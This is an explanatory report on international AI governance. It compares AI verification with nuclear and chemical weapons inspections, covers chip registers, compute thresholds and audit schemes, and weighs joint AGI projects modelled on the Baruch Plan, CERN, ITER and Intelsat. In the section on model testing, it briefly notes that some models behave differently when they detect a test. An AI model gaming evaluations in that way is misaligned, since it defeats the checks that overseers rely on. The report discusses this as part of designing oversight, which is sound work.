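In 2023 the IAEA checked 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras, bought 1,768 satellite images and spent 14,302 days in the field. In 2025 it made about 3,000 inspections and similar checks at more than 1,400 sites, according to Sada El-Balad. It has about 350 inspectors (heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*) and spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on this work. Frontier AI costs far more. At $30,000 each, the 161,000 chips in the example later in this section would cost $4.8 billion.

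If something looks wrong, the inspectors report it to the director general, who can take it to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. The Board can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA itself cannot punish anyone. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, can veto them.

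### What the inspectors found and missed

Iraq had joined the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at secret plants elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider powers.

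In response, IAEA members agreed in 1997 on a model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement. A country that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that inspectors looking for secret sites also receive tips from national agencies with spies and satellites.

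At the end of 2025, 138 countries with full safeguards had the Protocol in force. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material.

Many governments have not accepted the Protocol, and powerful ones don't always insist on it. In July 2026 the United States completed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that offers a path to enrichment technology without requiring the Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. A country that exports AI chips could weaken AI inspections in the same way if it put a sale or an alliance ahead of requiring them.

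South Africa is the best example of inspectors reconstructing a past nuclear programme. It had secretly built six bombs, but dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Inspectors compared years of operating records from its enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that anything was missing. However, South Africa wanted them to succeed, and gave them far more access to people and places than it was legally required to.

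In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. When inspectors asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for some years but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

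Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, fourteen years before its nuclear test, but other governments failed to stop it. In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN that the agency was still not monitoring the country's growing nuclear programme, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *IAEA dự báo điện hạt nhân toàn cầu có thể tăng*. A month earlier, he had published findings on a reactor that Syria's former government built in secret and Israel destroyed in 2007.

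### Iran since June 2025

Iran also hid enrichment work, until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. Inspectors confirmed much of the group's account, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted very close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and over the next few years Iran exceeded the limits and reduced the inspectors' access.

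On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained undeclared material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void ten weeks later. This chronology comes from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian as Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began in February 2026.

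Before the first attacks, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The IAEA now cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is or what state it is in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If all of it is enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA was supposed to be able to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it had not checked any of the stock for 17 months. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

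In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

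None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing its damaged plants, but inspections are meant to provide better assurance than that.

Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and that its enemies have used the inspectors' work as legal cover for bombing. Israel had its own intelligence and reasons to strike, so it might well have attacked without the Board's finding. Still, military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. A government that had to declare where its largest data centres are could reasonably worry that it was giving an enemy a list of targets.

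In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that governments might accept common rules to keep AI from escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons, because hardly anyone wants either to happen. But he doubts that an agency could settle governments' other disputes about AI.

### What chemical weapons inspectors add

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a ban that applies equally to all its members, including the great powers. It has about 100 inspectors, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared. The United States and Russia had owned most of those weapons, so both countries have let international inspectors into sensitive military sites.

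Any OPCW member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member with as little as 12 hours' notice, but none ever has. A challenge amounts to a public accusation, and the accused may retaliate with a challenge of its own. An AI agency should probably choose some sites for surprise visits at random, so that a visit doesn't imply suspicion.

Enforcement again depended on powerful states. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 because Syria had used chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. Wasil notes that no official OPCW investigation followed when the United States accused Russian troops of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024.

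Having no inspectors is worse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five agreements for lessons about AI. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

### What could inspectors count?

Nuclear accounting works because nobody can copy plutonium, so a plant that ships 5 kg has 5 kg less. But a developer can send its model's weights to someone else and still have them, and the copy fits on a few hard drives. Most proposals for AI inspections therefore start with chips, which are physical objects that people have to make, ship and power.

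Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear equipment. The goods that nuclear exporters jointly control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies. If those companies recorded every sale, an agency would have a good idea of who could train a frontier model.

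Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency monitor national regulators and that a Secure Chips Agreement deny advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency has not certified. This resembles the jurisdictional certification proposed by Trager and colleagues, but uses access to chips as the main incentive. Belfield expects the system to take years or decades to build, and he says his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training over many sites.

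An inspector could in principle account for a data centre's computing much as the IAEA accounts for a plant's nuclear material. Suppose a centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 10²⁶ operations in total over 30 days. The owner's records should show all of that capacity as training, customer use, repairs or idle time. As at the large plutonium plant, a small percentage error could hide something important. If 10% is unaccounted for, the gap is about 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

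The comparison also has a weakness, because the same AI chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so any missing amount is suspicious. Inspectors can count chips to learn what an owner could do with them, but they need other evidence to learn what the owner did.

### Which checks exist already?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's verification tools one by one for possible use on AI. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They presumably think the present tools are inadequate.

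| What inspectors would check | What exists | What is still proposed or in research |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Export licences, manufacturers' sales records | A world register of chips, random audits, location checks built into chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, building and electricity records | Regular visits by international inspectors |
| Training records | Developers' own logs, the EU's power to demand documents | Proof that the logs are true and complete |
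| Models | Tests by companies, government institutes and outside experts | Internationally agreed tests that a model can't recognise and game |
| Staff | Some legal protection for whistleblowers | Interviews by international inspectors, a safe way to report across borders |

A chip register could begin with existing serial numbers. Belfield suggests that sellers record each change of owner and that auditors check chips at random. If an owner has secretly moved 5% of its chips, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the owner has moved only 0.1%, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Small removals would therefore be hard to catch, and someone could build up a large stock of chips through many of them. The register would also have to include the millions of chips sold before it began. Owners' old purchase records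 might be as useful for this as South Africa's plant records were.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines, cooling and a lot of land. However, a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside serve a frontier developer or an online shop. Inspectors could count the chips on a visit, but no international body has the right to visit.

Once inside, inspectors would want to know what the chips had been used for. Researchers have proposed that a developer regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model during training. An inspector could later pick a short stretch at random, repeat the computation and check that it leads from one fingerprint to the next. Repeating a few stretches takes much less computation than repeating the entire run. But this can show only that a declared run took place as described. To look for undeclared runs, Belfield describes a scheme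 where an auditor sends a small puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be running something the owner has not reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work itself. These methods are still research, and nobody has shown that they would work against a government determined to cheat.

Testing models is the most developed kind of check. Government institutes and outside companies already do it, and the AI Office now can too. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities that nobody could have predicted from the amount of compute. But failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Inspectors also can't test models they don't know about.

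People may be the best source on the rest. An exiled group exposed Iran's secret plant, and a large hidden AI project would need many engineers, any of whom might talk. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Employees who spoke up in an authoritarian country would be in much more danger. Rewards for informants can backfire. When the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it might turn IAEA inspectors into spies. Grossi had to reassure Iran that his staff would protect confidential information.

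Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. This is quite plausible for a developer that lets auditors in. They can check that it ran a required test before release, or that a manager could not skip a security review. Such an audit would help much less against a project the auditors didn't know existed. To find one, inspectors would still need chip records, satellites and people willing to talk.

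### A threshold that shrinks every year

The amount of compute needed for a dangerous model changes quickly, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium will be the same in ten years because it depends on physics.

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, on chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so each chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The developer therefore needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²¹, or about 161,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 225 MW, roughly as much as 190,000 American homes.

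Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for the same training result by two-thirds each year. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is slightly slower than the rate supposed here, though the estimate was very uncertain.

| | Compute needed | Chips for 90 days | Power |
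|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 161,000 | 225 MW |
| After two years | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| After four years | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,000 | 3 MW |

A rule that applied above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover today's run but miss an equally capable model trained more than about 18 months later. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it after about three and a half years. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell as quickly, the IAEA would have to worry about 8 kg this year and less than 1 kg two years from now. The example also assumes that chips don't improve. With faster ones, the developer would need even fewer.

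Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep up with a yearly tripling, they would have to cut it from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁴ in four years. A 90-day run of that size needs only about 400 of the same chips, so many universities and medium-sized companies could then fall under rules meant for a few very large companies.

Belfield would instead raise the threshold over time, so that it always applied to only a few of the largest models. In 2024 he thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using 5 GW of power, would be possible by 2030. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from the newest and most capable models, but less sense if a certain ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, is dangerous no matter how many models have it. An agency worried about both dangers would need two thresholds, a high one that rises over time and a low one that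 falls.

Even a shrinking threshold gives governments some time. If only a few developers can build a dangerous model for the first two years, governments can inspect those few while others repair vulnerable software or prepare medical defences. In the example, the threshold after two years is still 18,000 chips, which would cost $540 million at $30,000 each, so inspectors would have a fairly large target. Although one copy of a finished model may need only a few chips, a government that wanted to run millions of copies would need data centres that inspectors could find.

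Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further, proposing an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit both dangerous AI research and the size of training runs until developers could proceed safely. Limiting research into efficiency would slow the fall in the compute needed to train a capable model. But a few people can do useful research with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips, which is far harder to inspect than a data centre.

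A compute threshold is probably best used to decide whom to inspect first. Belfield calls compute a proxy, useful mainly because people often learn what a model can do only after training it. A developer can stay below a threshold by dividing its work or building on someone else's model. Inspectors would have to compare compute records with tests of the finished models and investigate any apparent mismatch.

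### Can rivals inspect each other without giving away secrets?

The Alva Myrdal Centre describes a 1987 missile treaty under which Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket plant in Utah and American inspectors monitored one in the Soviet Union. The inspectors could see what left the factory without learning everything about how it was made. The arrangement needed no international agency, and each side had a strong reason to look carefully. The Centre expects an AI treaty to need a mix of this model and those of the IAEA and the OPCW.

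AI inspections would threaten secrets more directly than nuclear inspections do, because an inspector with access to a model's weights might copy the whole product, which a nuclear inspector can't do with a reactor. Developers also guard their training methods, which are among the things inspectors would most want to see. An inspected country might therefore allow too little access for the inspection to prove anything.

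Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, look for ways round this in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). They first turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector might be able to check that a data centre did no training run above an agreed size, whereas "our AI is safe" is too vague to check. They then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others and that more testing is needed before both countries could accept them.

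A computer inside the data centre might be able to check the secret records and report to the inspector only whether the developer had kept to the limit. Both governments would have to trust this computer, but the inspected side would fear that it contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspecting side would fear that its answer was rigged. The two countries could start by building the computer together, testing it on an old model whose weights are already public, and inviting each other's best engineers to try to break it.

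## Should the agency build advanced AI itself?

In early 1946 the US government asked a group of advisers how the world could stop countries from secretly building nuclear weapons. They concluded that inspection alone would never work, and proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Some researchers now suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which one international project would build all the most advanced systems. Governments would then have less need to know what everyone else's computers were doing.

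### The Baruch Plan

The advisers' proposal became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the advisers. Under the proposal, only the authority could enrich uranium, even for power stations. Any other enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. Countries could still do safer things, such as making isotopes for hospitals. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

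Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

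The Soviet Union had no bomb yet. Baruch's plan would have required it to stop trying to build one and to hand its uranium to an authority in which America's allies had most of the votes. The Americans would have kept their bombs for an unspecified time and their knowledge permanently. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its main counterweight to the Soviet army in return for a promise that nobody could check.

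In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme to build one the year before the talks, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that stopped it. If they are right, a better-drafted proposal would have failed too. An AI project that started while one country was ahead would face the same argument over who gives up what first.

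### Would a monopoly need fewer inspections?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, apply the advisers' argument to AI. If governments only limit the size of training runs, developers keep their data centres, and inspectors have to check what each one is used for. If a single international body controlled the chips needed for the most advanced systems, inspectors would mostly have to track chips to check that nobody else had collected enough to build such systems, rather than supervise every country's training runs.

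The agency's size might also protect its monopoly. If the biggest projects keep getting the best results, an agency with the pooled resources of, say, the United States and the EU could get so far ahead that a country that cheated would be unable to catch up.

A monopoly works only while dangerous systems need a lot of chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if even modest systems could help someone make a biological weapon, the world would need some form of global verification as well. Since the compute needed for a given result keeps falling, the agency would have to monitor ever smaller collections of chips, and the monopoly would gradually lose its advantage over a ban.

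They also concede that a monopoly would erode national sovereignty and put great power in one place. A state or group of states might capture the body and shut the others out, and poorer countries would have particular reason to fear this. As a precaution, starting any large training run could require a digital key from each of several governments. The body could also put its data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them if it had to.

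Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers agreeing not to develop a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They use this as evidence against verified limits on AI, but it is also evidence against an agency monopoly, which would require major powers to give up developing the same kind of technology. They conclude that it is too early to choose, although they think the easiest arrangement to set up would be for the leading countries to keep the technology and deny it to the rest.

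### What happened to earlier joint projects

No international body has monopolised a dangerous technology, but governments have shared the cost and control of several large technical projects. Three come up often in debates about AI.

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic research in particle physics | An experimental reactor to show that nuclear fusion could supply energy | A commercial satellite network for calls and television |
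| Funding | Members pay roughly in proportion to national income | The EU pays about 45% of construction and six other members about 9% each, mostly in parts they make | Members invested in proportion to their use and earned a return |
| Votes | One per country | Unanimous for the biggest decisions, otherwise weighted by contribution | Weighted by use |
| Results | Published for everyone | Shared among the members | Members jointly owned the satellites and had free access to the technical data |
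| Outcome | Major discoveries since the 1950s | Still under construction, decades late and far over budget | Global coverage within five years; privatised in 2001 |

CERN began in 1954 with 12 European countries and now has about twice as many. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web while working there, and its scientists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. But its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, went well over budget, started three years late in 2008, and broke down nine days later, staying offline for more than a year. CERN's members rarely had reason to fear one another's share of the results, because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value and the founding convention bars military work. Frontier AI has a lot of commercial and military value, so an AI agency's members would be much less willing to publish everything.

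ITER shows that rivals can at least build something together. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and its members include the United States, China and Russia, all of which stayed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and start the reactor in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion. Under a 2024 plan, research will start in 2034 and the reactor will not run on its full fuel mix until 2039.

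ITER is late partly because of how its members share the work. Each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they contribute mostly parts instead of money. South Korea and Europe, for example, make different sections of the same steel chamber, and engineers had to repair the misshapen edges of some sections before they could weld the chamber together. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, also blame the delays on unsteady political and financial support. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. A fusion reactor would still be useful after such delays, but an AI model that arrived ten years late would not.

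### How Intelsat shared out votes

Intelsat was much faster. The US government committed by law to a global satellite system in August 1962 and signed an agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964. The first satellite was launched the following April. By 1969 the system reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the satellite network alone. It had the technology, and Comsat, the company it created to run the system, raised $200 million from investors. But it was competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of poorer countries. It also expected the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system that mainly served rich countries. The Europeans considered building a rival network, realised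 they couldn't, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes at first. Its share would shrink as more countries joined, but the rules guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent.

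The others had some power too, because 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so even with all three on its side, the United States needed a European vote to approve a launch contract. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the requirement for contracts and a few other matters dropped to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision and bargain over it, but they couldn't block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

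These terms were temporary. The Europeans accepted them partly because the United States promised to renegotiate, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink in the meantime. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, no matter how much the country used the system. Comsat also lost its role as manager by the end of the decade, and members found it easier to set up their own regional networks.

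Intelsat also avoided ITER's trouble with parts. Comsat bought satellites from competing companies, and a country's firms were entitled to contracts only if they matched their competitors on price and quality.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this history fits artificial general intelligence (AGI) in ways that CERN's does not. By AGI it means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. AGI would have mostly commercial uses, as satellites did, and private companies would probably build it. Intelsat also gave the leading country enough control to make joining attractive. Forethought offers Intelsat as an addition to models such as CERN, but doesn't claim it is clearly better.

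The comparison with Intelsat has weak points, several of which Forethought raises itself. Armed forces could launch separate satellites for secret messages, whereas a general AI system might be useful for almost any military task. The United States depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan for AI chips but had no such dependence for satellites. This gives allies more bargaining power but could slow negotiations. Intelsat also had no serious competitor, because the Soviet Union was behind and had little need for a worldwide network, while China is much closer to the United States in AI.

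### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill turned the idea into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks governments should have a good design ready in case they suddenly want one.

The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. The project would pay one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

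The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, whether or not they joined, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to later members, including companies. Only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

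If votes followed ownership exactly, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points for a major decision, about as many as all the other founders have together. It would also need at least five of those eight countries to agree. The others could never outvote it, since they would have at most 48%. Their only power, like that of Intelsat's founders, would be to stop the leading country from acting alone on major decisions.

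MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full weights.

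Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with members. The project would depend partly on the same market pressure as jurisdictional certification, and would have the same difficulty with a country as large as China.

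As with Intelsat, the first agreement would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This is probably the riskiest part of Intelsat's design to copy. Intelsat's smaller members could wait because they expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI made the lead grow, the United States would have little reason to give up control afterwards, and the others would have less power to insist.

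### The access cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed permission before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to sort users by nationality, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Officials worried that people could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for hacking.

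The government eased some restrictions on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and work with the government on standards for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. OpenAI meanwhile limited a new model to partners the administration had approved.

The immediate damage abroad was probably small, because Fable 5 had gone on general release only that week (AP, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026) and Anthropic's older models remained available. But this was the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model. Foreign governments learned that a single letter from Washington could take away a system their companies had started to rely on, without warning and for reasons they had no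 chance to contest.

### Could the middle powers build their own?

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) had warned of this seven months earlier in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The 29-author paper, led by a researcher at Oxford, addresses "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and some compute but can't keep up with the frontier alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese models and become dependent on the sellers, or do without them and fall behind. Freely available models help, but the developer's government might stop the release of the best ones once they become dangerous enough.

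The blueprint recommends a partnership with a few central laboratories, shared data centres and managers who can act without waiting for every member to agree. Countries could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and receive rights to the resulting models in return. These are its estimates of what the leading projects would cost:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
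| Largest computer cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues get these figures by extending past growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and they warn that the method is unreliable. At the same rate, the largest run would cost about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could afford $38 billion, but hardly $1 trillion. The lower figures cover only one run and one cluster, and a leading developer may need several of each, plus many experiments that fail.

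The bridge powers also start far behind the United States in computing power. In the October 2025 data that the blueprint uses, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000, about one-fourteenth as much. The EU planned to build five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. A training run that used 161,000 chips for three months would take up most of two gigafactories, so such a run is technically possible if the EU builds them on time and other users can wait.

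According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count includes people born in Europe or India who have worked in California for years. The partnership would have to persuade them to leave some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

A bigger problem is that most of the chips would be American. Once trained, a joint model would protect members from an order like the one of June 2026, but the same Commerce Department could refuse to let them buy chips for the next model. The authors acknowledge this dependence and say that ending it would need separate investment in chipmaking.

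Tan and colleagues would start much smaller, by having countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain combine their national laboratories and AI companies into a Public AI Company modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970 because no European company could compete with the Americans on its own, and Spain and Britain joined later. Each country specialised in certain parts, such as the wings in Britain, and Airbus sold the finished planes.

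In their view, a "CERN for AI" would have the wrong incentives, because researchers would publish papers without making anything people wanted to use. The new company would sell one service under one brand, while national partners adapted the models to local languages and ran them in local data centres. A team of ten could build a first version from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. To avoid ITER's problems, the company would begin with about four laboratories, give no country a permanent quota of the work, and agree in advance on how to close down if it failed.

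Their own figures show how hard it would be to find customers. ChatGPT had almost 80% of the world's chatbot market in July 2025, while the French company Mistral had less than 4% even in France. Governments could help by promising to buy the new company's services, as they once supported Airbus. But Airbus did not deliver more planes than Boeing until 2003, 33 years after its founding, and an airliner stays competitive for much longer than an AI model.

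### Another racer, or a way to slow the race?

A partnership of bridge powers would not restrain anyone else. If it succeeded, the United States and China would have one more competitor, and all three would have reason to hurry. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could focus on reliable systems and attract researchers who dislike how private companies work, which might push those companies to be more careful. That is possible, but governments that had spent tens of billions of euros catching up would also face pressure to release something soon.

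MacAskill's plan deals with the problem better, because its members would stop competing with one another. With a large enough lead, the project could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. To get that lead, however, it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and thinks the added control is worth it. If China stayed out and kept pace, the project would still speed up AGI but would not have the lead it needed to pause.

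The comparison between the two plans reverses when it comes to concentration of power. A successful partnership of bridge powers would leave the world with more independent developers, whereas MacAskill's project is meant to leave only one. He lists the abuse of power among his main worries and relies on the voting rules and shutdown switches to prevent it. He also argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to turn into a dictatorship, since each member would demand protection from the others. His plan does look safer than a purely American monopoly, but he acknowledges that its advantage over several well-regulated companies is much less clear.

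If an agency that built advanced AI also enforced the rules on other developers, it would have to judge its own models. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until critics persuaded Congress in 1974 that one body shouldn't do both. An international project would need an outside inspector at least as much as a private developer does.

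Some supporters of binding limits regard a joint laboratory as a distraction. They think governments already know enough to forbid the most dangerous kinds of development, and mainly lack the will to do it. Voters would accept a laboratory more readily than a ban, so ministers could announce one and feel that they had dealt with the problem. Governments are most likely to fund a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading developers, which would do little for safety. Getting those developers to stop competing and merge might do a lot, but it would be at least as hard to negotiate as a treaty.

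The bridge powers' best argument for building advanced AI is that they now have little to bargain with. If they had a strong model of their own, or at least people who knew how to build one, Washington and Beijing would have more reason to listen to them about limits on AI. But developing either could take years, and they already have some leverage through Dutch chipmaking machines and the European market.

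Governments can also create both a shared laboratory and a separate regulator. Western European countries founded CERN in 1954 and helped to found the IAEA three years later, and the two did not interfere with each other. But CERN did nothing to limit nuclear weapons and was not expected to. A shared AI laboratory would likewise not restrict other developers unless its members also agreed on limits and a way to enforce them.

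## What would make states join, comply and stay?

A government will keep to a limit on AI if it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A simple game between two states gives a rough idea of how much punishment or trust this would take.

### Restrain or race

Suppose two leading states each decide whether to hold back the most dangerous AI development or race ahead with it. The table shows how much each state values each outcome, with State A's number first. The numbers are illustrative.

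| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

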